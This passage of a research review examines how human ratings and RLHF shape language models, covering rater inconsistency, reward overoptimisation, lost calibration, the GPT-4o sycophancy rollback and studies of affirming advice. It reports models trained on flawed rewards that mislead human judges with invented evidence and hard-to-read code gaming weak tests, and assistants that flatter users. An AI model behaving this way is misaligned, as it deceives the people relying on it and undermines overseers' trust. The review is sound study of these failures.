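A lean of 2 percentage points would be very hard to notice in a sample of a few hundred comparisons. These figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements of real raters.

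The formula is too simple for whole answers of different lengths, though it is more plausible when the lengths are similar. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the bias as written would favour very short answers. Yet Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers, up to the point where repetition became a problem. Arguably, not all of the preference for conventional answers should count as a bias either. When two answers are equally correct, the more conventional one can be easier to read, which gives raters a good reason to choose it.

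More comparisons of the same kind would not remove the effect, since it would exist even in a perfectly estimated reward. But Skobelev and colleagues argue that a loss of variety is not inevitable in language models. When they fine-tuned four models on enough real survey responses, the variety of the models' answers came close to that of the people surveyed. This fine-tuning used next-token prediction, not ratings.

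### Ratings that change when the answer doesn't

Some ratings may not express a settled preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on research into opinion surveys, where Converse found in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave nearly random answers. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers that people give only because someone asked, without holding a view. In other cases, people form a judgment on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.

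Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people give scores out of 100. In PRISM, they compared scores that the same person gave to nearly identical prompts and answers. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20 per cent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

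In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

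The scores in these examples are clearly unstable, but explaining why takes more interpretation. The researchers looked at 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given very different scores to exactly the same answer. They sorted the cases by likely cause, classing 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They made this distinction largely from the content. They treated a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about, so they classed all the inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. Because the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

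Unstable ratings do less damage if they vary at random than if they vary systematically with something irrelevant, such as wording. If someone prefers answer A three times out of four, the Bradley-Terry formula represents this well as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

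They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. A simpler possibility is that a filter for consistency tends to keep people who give high scores, because someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter could then change the verdicts even if the people it removed had sincere views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

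Both datasets record scores, while most RLHF uses comparisons. People may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one on a 100-point scale, so these rates of inconsistency may not apply to comparisons.

### A proposed audit of raters' working conditions

A rater's judgment might also change over a working day. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who spend long periods under stress or reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional support. They present this as a hypothesis, explain it with illustrative numbers, and include a plan for testing it.

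Suppose 20 per cent of comparisons come from raters in such a state, and that it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, for instance from 50 to 53 per cent. Hiring more raters under the same conditions leaves the 3 points in place, because the average doesn't change. If the raters' judgments are correlated, the extra raters also add less information than their number suggests. For groups of n raters with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

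1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Evidence of such conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where journalists and researchers have documented low pay, heavy workloads and repeated exposure to violent material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare assistants' answers. They predict that raters will favour unconditional support more as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires companies' records of who rated what and when, which outsiders usually don't have. The hypothesis would be weaker if ratings stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

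Another prediction is that a finished assistant's comforting style should be strongest when users are in distress and weakest on neutral questions. Outsiders can check this, but a positive result would be hard to interpret, because the company might have deliberately trained its assistant to support distressed users. That would produce much the same pattern even if the raters were calm.

### What agreement between raters can show

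Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how much raters agree. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which take work to check. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on which response raters preferred and how strongly, and got 0.49. They used a different statistic and task, so these figures don't show that one group of raters was better than the other.

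Wang and colleagues raised their measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 by cleaning the data. They kept the three most similar ratings of each pair of answers, then dropped pairs where those three were still far apart or their average showed no clear preference. This probably makes the data easier to learn from. But choosing the most similar ratings would increase measured agreement even among people who rated at random, so 0.49 is a better guide to how often people agree about answers.

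High agreement shows that raters respond to the same things, but not that their ratings are correct. If every rater believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will all agree on the wrong answer. Taking a majority vote can make the result less accurate than a single rater's judgement. If five independent raters each have a 60 per cent chance of picking the true answer, the majority picks it 68 per cent of the time. But if a persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

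Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Raters may disagree because they are careless, because the answers are equally good, or because they want different things, like the students in the Pell Grant example. Ghafouri and colleagues add that two people can each be consistent and still disagree, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Asking the same person twice can reveal unstable judgments but not this difference in interpretation. Detecting a mistake that raters share requires an outside check, such as the careful fact-checking that Hosking and colleagues did themselves.

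### How much of a bias reaches the trained model

Measuring a bias in raters is not enough to predict how strong it will be in a model trained on their ratings. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature was about 6 percentage points. If agreeing answers win 56 per cent of comparisons, the reward gap is about 0.24. For a model that starts out agreeing with a false claim 30 per cent of the time, the reweighting formula then gives 35 per cent at a pressure of 1 and 83 per cent at a pressure of 10.

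Other preferences in the data can offset a bias. Sharma and colleagues found that raters also reward truthfulness, so a false answer gains from agreeing with the user but loses for being untrue. The balance may vary by type of question, and it depends on whether raters can tell what is true.

The reward model also has to generalise from the examples it gets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general. An assistant could then become sycophantic even if its raters judged every answer well. Fixing raters' mistakes would not prevent this, because the dataset would also need enough cases in which the user is wrong and the raters prefer a correction.

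## Experiments on models before and after training on ratings

Training may dilute or magnify a bias in raters' choices, so researchers also train models on ratings and test them before and after. Both versions share the same network and pretraining, which rules out many of the differences that complicate comparisons between finished models. But training on ratings is usually only one of several things developers do to a model between the two tests. Most of these experiments use next-token models, and the exception is LLaDA 1.5, a masked diffusion model.

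### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred it about as often, so the model had learned more than the first group's particular preferences.

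Part of this lead came from comparing an assistant with a base model that only continues text. When the researchers put a few well-chosen examples at the start of GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85 to 71 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.9, so a good prompt closed about half of the gap without any training.

InstructGPT also made fewer things up. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3 added other information 41 per cent of the time and InstructGPT 21 per cent. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gains were small but statistically significant. The exception was the final 1.3-billion-parameter model, which raters had preferred to a model 100 times larger but which did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of its own size. The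 paper's acknowledgements thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated the gains.

The results on toxic text suggest that InstructGPT had mainly become better at following instructions. It wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for maximum bias, InstructGPT's outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's.

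### Demonstrations or ratings

InstructGPT learned first from written demonstrations and then from ratings. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors liked the models trained on ratings most, followed by the model trained only on demonstrations, GPT-3 with a good prompt, and plain GPT-3. Training on ratings therefore improved the model beyond what demonstrations had achieved.

The order is different for made-up information. The paper's chart shows that the model trained only on demonstrations made up information less often than the final InstructGPT. So the ratings can't explain the drop from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, and the rating stage seems to have reversed part of it. This fits the instructions OpenAI gave the contractors who labelled the training data, which were to put helpfulness above truthfulness.

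Ratings influenced even the model trained on demonstrations. The researchers trained it for 16 passes over the data and used the reward model to choose which version to keep. Its loss on unseen demonstrations rose after the first pass, but further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Choosing a version by prediction loss would have meant stopping much earlier, with a model that people liked less.

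The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred the responses of the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers think this is partly because public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing.

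Mixing ordinary text prediction into the rating stage hardly changed contractors' preferences, but it removed much of the drop in scores that stage had caused on standard language tests. It also worked better than a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests. Contractors comparing answers to customers' prompts had little chance to notice such losses, so training on their ratings did little to prevent them.

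### Preference scores during pretraining

Developers usually add preferences after a model has learned to imitate text of every quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used preference scores from the start of training. They trained next-token models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, in separate experiments on avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows a style guide.

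Their most successful method, conditional training, puts a marker before each sentence or line of code to show whether its score is good or bad. The model then learns by ordinary next-token prediction. When the model is used, the software starts the output with the marker for good text. This works because the marker is part of the context for each prediction. With a marker for true sentences, a model could learn to write "Canberra" as Australia's capital even if most writers had said Sydney, but only if someone scored the sentences correctly.

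The average toxicity score of the model's outputs fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training, which lets a model learn language and facts from bad text without imitating it by default. Conditional training matched or slightly beat ordinary pretraining on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but did worse at solving programming problems. Deleting low-rated documents also worked well, but for personal information and code it harmed the model's general ability more than any other method.

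To compare this with the usual order of training, Korbak and colleagues pretrained models normally for half or nine-tenths of the training, then used the scores for the rest. The models trained to avoid personal information produced about 1.3 detected items per 1,000 characters when trained with the scores throughout, 1.8 when trained with them for the second half, and 2.3 for only the last tenth. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out personal information, the model trained with scores throughout took ten rounds to do as badly as a late-trained model did after one. Early training had not made it safe, since it was still getting worse in the tenth round.

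The researchers conclude that teaching a model good behaviour from the start is better than having it unlearn bad behaviour. However, their comparison can't fully separate the effect of when a model trained on scored text from the effect of how much it trained on, because a model that had the scores throughout also saw two to ten times as much scored text. The comparison also leaves out RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty but excluded it because it did worse than fine-tuning on scored text.

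Programs, not people, rated the training text for this experiment. The toxicity scores came from a classifier built on RoBERTa, a masked encoder, and trained on comments that people had labelled. Software rules checked the code, and rules and a trained name-finder together detected personal information. The same programs scored the finished models, so the experiment would miss any bad text they failed to detect.

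### Preferences for a masked diffusion model

LLaDA 1.5 combines masked-word prediction and human rating most directly. To make it, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the version of LLaDA that had learned from 4.5 million demonstrations and trained it on 350,000 preference pairs with a form of DPO.

DPO uses four log-probabilities for each pair of answers. The trained model and the starting model each provide one for the preferred answer and one for the rejected answer. A masked diffusion model normally provides only a bound on each log-probability, and the software's estimate of that bound depends on which tokens it randomly masks.

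These random errors raise the average loss even when they average to zero. Suppose the four numbers should combine to a score of 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. If noise makes the score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, the average score is still 0, but the average loss is 1.13. The loss curve is steeper on the negative side, so a score that is too low raises the loss more than an equally high one reduces it. Zhu and colleagues prove that reducing the variance of the score limits both this bias and the noise in the loss.

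They estimate each bound from eight random maskings, each at a different masking rate, which they prove is the best way to use a fixed number of maskings. They also hide the same tokens when estimating the trained model's bound and the starting model's, so that errors common to both cancel in the subtraction. For example, if each estimate has a typical error of 3 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error of the difference is 1.3, compared with 4.2 if the maskings were separate.

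The trained model gained 4.7 points on school mathematics, 3.0 and 1.8 on two programming tests, and 4.0 on a test of following precise instructions. It also gained 4.3 on Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. The gains in mathematics and programming can't come only from a more pleasing style, because those tests check whether the answer or program is right.

LLaDA 1.5 shows that preference training can improve a model pretrained with masked prediction. It is weaker evidence about human ratings, because *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* describes the training as using a reward model, so the preferences may have come from people only indirectly. The main comparison is with the same model before preference training, so some of the gain could have come from training on 350,000 more good answers, whether or not the model also learned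 which answers to avoid. Without a next-token model trained on the same pairs, the experiment can't show which kind of pretraining benefits more from preferences.

### When more reward makes answers worse

A language model optimised far enough against a reward model starts to gain reward from the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised next-token models against the smaller reward models.

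As the pressure increased, the smaller model's reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score is set to zero. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much the first steps help, and b measures how quickly errors in the reward begin to matter.

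For best-of-N selection, d depends only on the number of answers to choose from. The table uses made-up constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

With these constants, the answer the reward model picks from a million is worse than the one it picks from four. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance.

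Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, while a penalty for divergence did little that stopping early would not.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition in this experiment, so the fall in quality came entirely from the smaller models' failure to learn them, and perfect raters would not prevent it. Real raters' mistakes are a separate problem that a gold score can't measure. The fitted constants describe one family of models imitating another model, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop training on people's ratings.

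### Confidence after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives figures for the loss of calibration that Kalai and colleagues discuss. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after.

A model can lose calibration without losing knowledge. Suppose a base model chooses between two answers to each question, gives its preferred answer a probability of 70 per cent, and is right 70 per cent of the time. If training cubes both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, as a preference for familiar text could, the preferred answer's probability rises to about 93 per cent. The model still picks the same answers and is right 70 per cent of the time, but it is now overconfident by 23 percentage points. Flattening the probabilities again would restore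 its calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that a single adjustment of this kind largely repaired the calibration of a model trained with RLHF, which suggests that much of the information about its uncertainty had survived.

These measurements concern the probabilities a model gives to answer options, which users rarely see. A model could be well calibrated in this sense and still write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" without hedging. The GPT-4 comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings.

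### Answers that became more convincing

Reward can also rise because a model gets better at persuading people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers the models gave before and after training.

For the first task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the second task, a programming model of similar size received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests.

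They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The first group could see the passage but had only three minutes for each question. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, so they would have had to read over 1,000 words a minute to finish one. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs.

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval did.

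| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it. In the first experiment, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

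The people's written comments and the models' answers suggest why. The original model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent. Both made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing and in one case included made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. One of its wrong programs passed all of a student's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set.

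Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Because the starting models and the training algorithm stayed the same, this suggests that the flawed reward caused the persuasive wrong answers, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

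### Missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that these experiments followed a standard RLHF procedure. They had planned to build on the work, and noticed that each model they trained with its code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions.

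The code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened training stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would get about 56 per cent right. Even if partial clues raised that a little, a model that started at about 52 per cent had almost no room to become more accurate, though it could still become more persuasive.

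The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the story, they could not check whether a quotation was invented. Wen and colleagues' appendix lists only these inputs for the task-specific reward model. But the same table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, although the code provided part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what each model received.

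Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model received quotations marked as verified or unverified. This time, accuracy rose along with reward. The critique reports the increase as from 49 to 72 per cent in one place and from 36 to 70 per cent in another. An accuracy of 36 per cent is below chance for two options, perhaps because some responses ended before giving an answer.

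They then cut the story text again but kept the other two changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the story clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, although it had when they reran the original code. The new model, the new prompts, or both must have removed that pattern. This contradicts the critique's own summary, which blames the missing text entirely. The researchers did not test the model and the prompts separately, so it is unknown which change was responsible.

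The rerun also tests a narrower claim than the original. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people's approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model with accuracy near chance could still have learned to write more convincing arguments. Testing this would have required people to judge the arguments, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

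The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two automated tests that crudely imitate human checking, so the result is only indirect evidence about ratings.

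### The original authors' reply

One version of the critique includes a reply by the original authors. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to simulate supervisors who can't check everything. People with limited time can't compare every answer with a long article, and earlier studies also used judges who lacked the text. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular reinforcement-learning software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to.

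They also defend the word "unintended". They never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. The people who judged the answers differed considerably from the reward models, so the training had not directly required the model to fool these people. In their reply, they call intentionality a spectrum and stand by the original claim.

The defence is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the language model. A supervisor who can't check an answer is a realistic problem, and Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observation predicts that it causes trouble. But the judges in one of the earlier studies had help that these reward models lacked, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations. The reply also doesn't explain why it would be realistic to ask a model about a story while withholding most of it. The original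 paper presented its results as the outcome of "standard, innocuous practices", but this doesn't describe training a model that usually had no way to find the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they mention cases in public products, where models learned from users' reactions instead of paid raters' judgments. But they object to treating this experiment as a measure of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. The table's increases on the passage questions are best read as what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to be right.

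### A measure of indifference to truth

Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, approached the problem without asking whether people were fooled. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. Their index compares the probability that a model privately gives to a statement with whether it asserts the statement to a user:

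index = 1 − |correlation between probability and assertion|

An index of 0 means the model's claims follow its probabilities perfectly, and an index of 1 means they are unrelated. The researchers reported a higher index after RLHF.

Because the index uses the absolute value of the correlation, a model that always asserted the opposite of what it considered probable could also score 0. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to keep track of the truth, and a bullshitter, who doesn't, but it means that a low index doesn't prove honesty. The index is also valid only if the model's probabilities accurately reflect what it has learned. Post-training changed GPT-4's probabilities, so a model's index could rise because training distorted its probabilities, even if its claims to users stayed the same.

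### Changes that begin before the ratings

Researchers often study what post-training does by comparing a published base model with its finished assistant, which is easy to do. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared such pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled features such as the location, genre and main character's name.

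The finished models' stories were much less varied than the base models'. Variety increased with model size among base models but generally decreased with size among finished models. Asking the finished models for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the base models' level.

This narrowing can occur without ratings, although raters may add to it by favouring familiar text. Springer and colleagues found the same narrowing in models that they trained only on example answers. The better a model predicted new examples of this kind, the less varied its stories became, and training on more examples narrowed them further. A set of example answers covers fewer subjects and styles than the web, and next-token prediction teaches a model to match that narrower range. Larger models can match it more closely, which would explain why they lose more variety.

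The researchers reduced this loss of variety by having models predict a short description of a text's subject before the text itself. During post-training, they excluded the descriptions from the training loss so that the model kept the range of subjects from pretraining while learning a new way to write about them. On the story test, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base, without changing the ratings.

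Researchers can't attribute a difference between a base model and a finished assistant to ratings unless they also have a version from just before the rating stage. InstructGPT has such a version, and including it in the comparison changes the explanation for the drop in made-up information. Even with this version, the effect of people's choices is mixed with the effects of the reward model's errors and extra practice at writing answers. To isolate the choices, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with the raters' real preferences and the other with winners picked at random. Any consistent difference between the copies would come from what the raters preferred.

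## Observations of assistants in public use

Developers rarely publish that kind of comparison for the assistants they release publicly. Outsiders can study how an assistant behaves, but they usually don't know which part of its training changed. OpenAI described one case in unusual detail, an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. It withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. GPT-4o and the other assistants below are next-token models, as far as their developers have described them, so this evidence doesn't concern masked prediction.

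### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

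OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback but gave no details of the training. The programmer Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the second explanation, the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse. A newsletter summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, gives a simpler explanation than OpenAI's, attributing the problem to overtraining on the clicks.

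OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial individually. The reweighting formula for RLHF shows how several small changes can have a large combined effect. Suppose a starting model flatters users in 30 per cent of its answers, the optimisation pressure is 10, and flattering answers get 0.3 less reward than frank ones. After training, the model flatters users 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose that each of three changes gives flattery an extra 0.15 of reward:

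| Changes made | Reward gap in favour of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 2% |
| One | −0.15 | 9% |
| Two | 0 | 30% |
| All three | +0.15 | 66% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find that flattery rose to 9 per cent and might overlook the increase. This figure is invented, and OpenAI has not published the real figures.

### Users' clicks and annotators' choices

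A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer to their own question by any standard they like, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers under written instructions. OpenAI also receives these ratings only from users who choose to click.

Users sometimes know more than a paid annotator could. Someone who asked how to fix a printer can report whether the advice worked, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who asks whether they were right to shout at their sister is rating an answer that praises or criticises them. An annotator has less at stake, though annotators have biases too.

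OpenAI had checked the update with automated tests, safety tests, hands-on use by its experts, and A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users like flattery, it will raise both the reward in training and the A/B results. The experts' judgment was more independent, and some of them had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a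 release even when the A/B results are good.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for a similar fault in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They studied personal advice, where there is often no fact to check, and measured how often a model affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. They found that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did.

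The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in newspaper columns. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In each case, the community had said yes. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature on university documents.

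| Prompts | People's affirmation rate | Models' average affirmation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 48 higher |
| Disputes in which the community blamed the user | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful actions | not measured | 47% |

The "48 higher" is probably in percentage points, because the chart labels it as the difference from the human rate of 39 per cent. That would put the models at about 87 per cent, whereas a relative increase would put them at about 58 per cent.

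For the advice requests and harmful actions, the rates count only answers that clearly affirmed the user's action or clearly did not. The typical model gave 885 such answers to the 3,027 requests for advice. The rest were neutral, or helped the user without commenting on the action. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also divided the number of clear affirmations by the total number of requests. By that measure, two models, from Mistral and Qwen, affirmed users less often than people did, while the others still affirmed them more often.

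The Reddit disputes are weaker evidence of favouritism than the table suggests. People's rate of siding with the user is zero only because the researchers picked posts where the community had ruled against the user. In the main test, each model had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the user 50 per cent of the time. The models' rate of 51 per cent shows that they were bad at predicting the community's verdict. To show that they favoured the user, the test would also need disputes in which the community had taken the user's side. When the models could answer freely, their rate was 56 per cent.

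The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so excessive affirmation was not unique to that update. Newer models may behave differently, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What people made of an affirming assistant

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person a Reddit community had blamed in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

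The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an affirming reply than after a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
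| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the affirming replies more and were more willing to use the same source again. They rated a reply more highly when the researchers said it came from a person, but the effect on their judgment of the dispute was about the same. A warmer tone didn't change that effect either.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the affirming model was biased in their favour. In the preprint's analysis of their written comments about the AI, 7 per cent of those with the affirming model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those with the critical one.

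These experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences could come partly from the critical model. Its instructions in the live chat were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most friends would be. Some participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being affirmed. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

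### From a better rating to a more flattering model

The quality ratings matter for training because developers could use the same kind of rating as a reward. In the live chat, affirmation raised the average rating by 0.46 points. Cheng and colleagues' margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the affirming group would give a higher rating than one from the critical group about 59 per cent of the time.

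Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. A model that affirms users 30 per cent of the time before training would do so 38 per cent of the time after training at a pressure of 1, and 94 per cent at a pressure of 10. The calculation leaves out anything else in the reward that favours frankness. It also treats ratings by different people as if one person had compared both replies, though someone who saw both might choose differently.

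Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. They infer this from what participants liked, as they did not train any models on the participants' ratings. They also argue that companies would have a commercial incentive for flattery even without such training, because people are more likely to return to an assistant that affirms them. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated, Scientists Warn* reports that none of the companies the Associated Press asked about the study commented on it directly, but Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

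A rating given at the end of a conversation can't reflect what happens afterwards. A user might give a high rating to an assistant that advised them not to apologise, then lose a friend as a result. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when users later discover that the advice was bad, but it would help less when they never connect the lost friendship with the advice or still think they were right.

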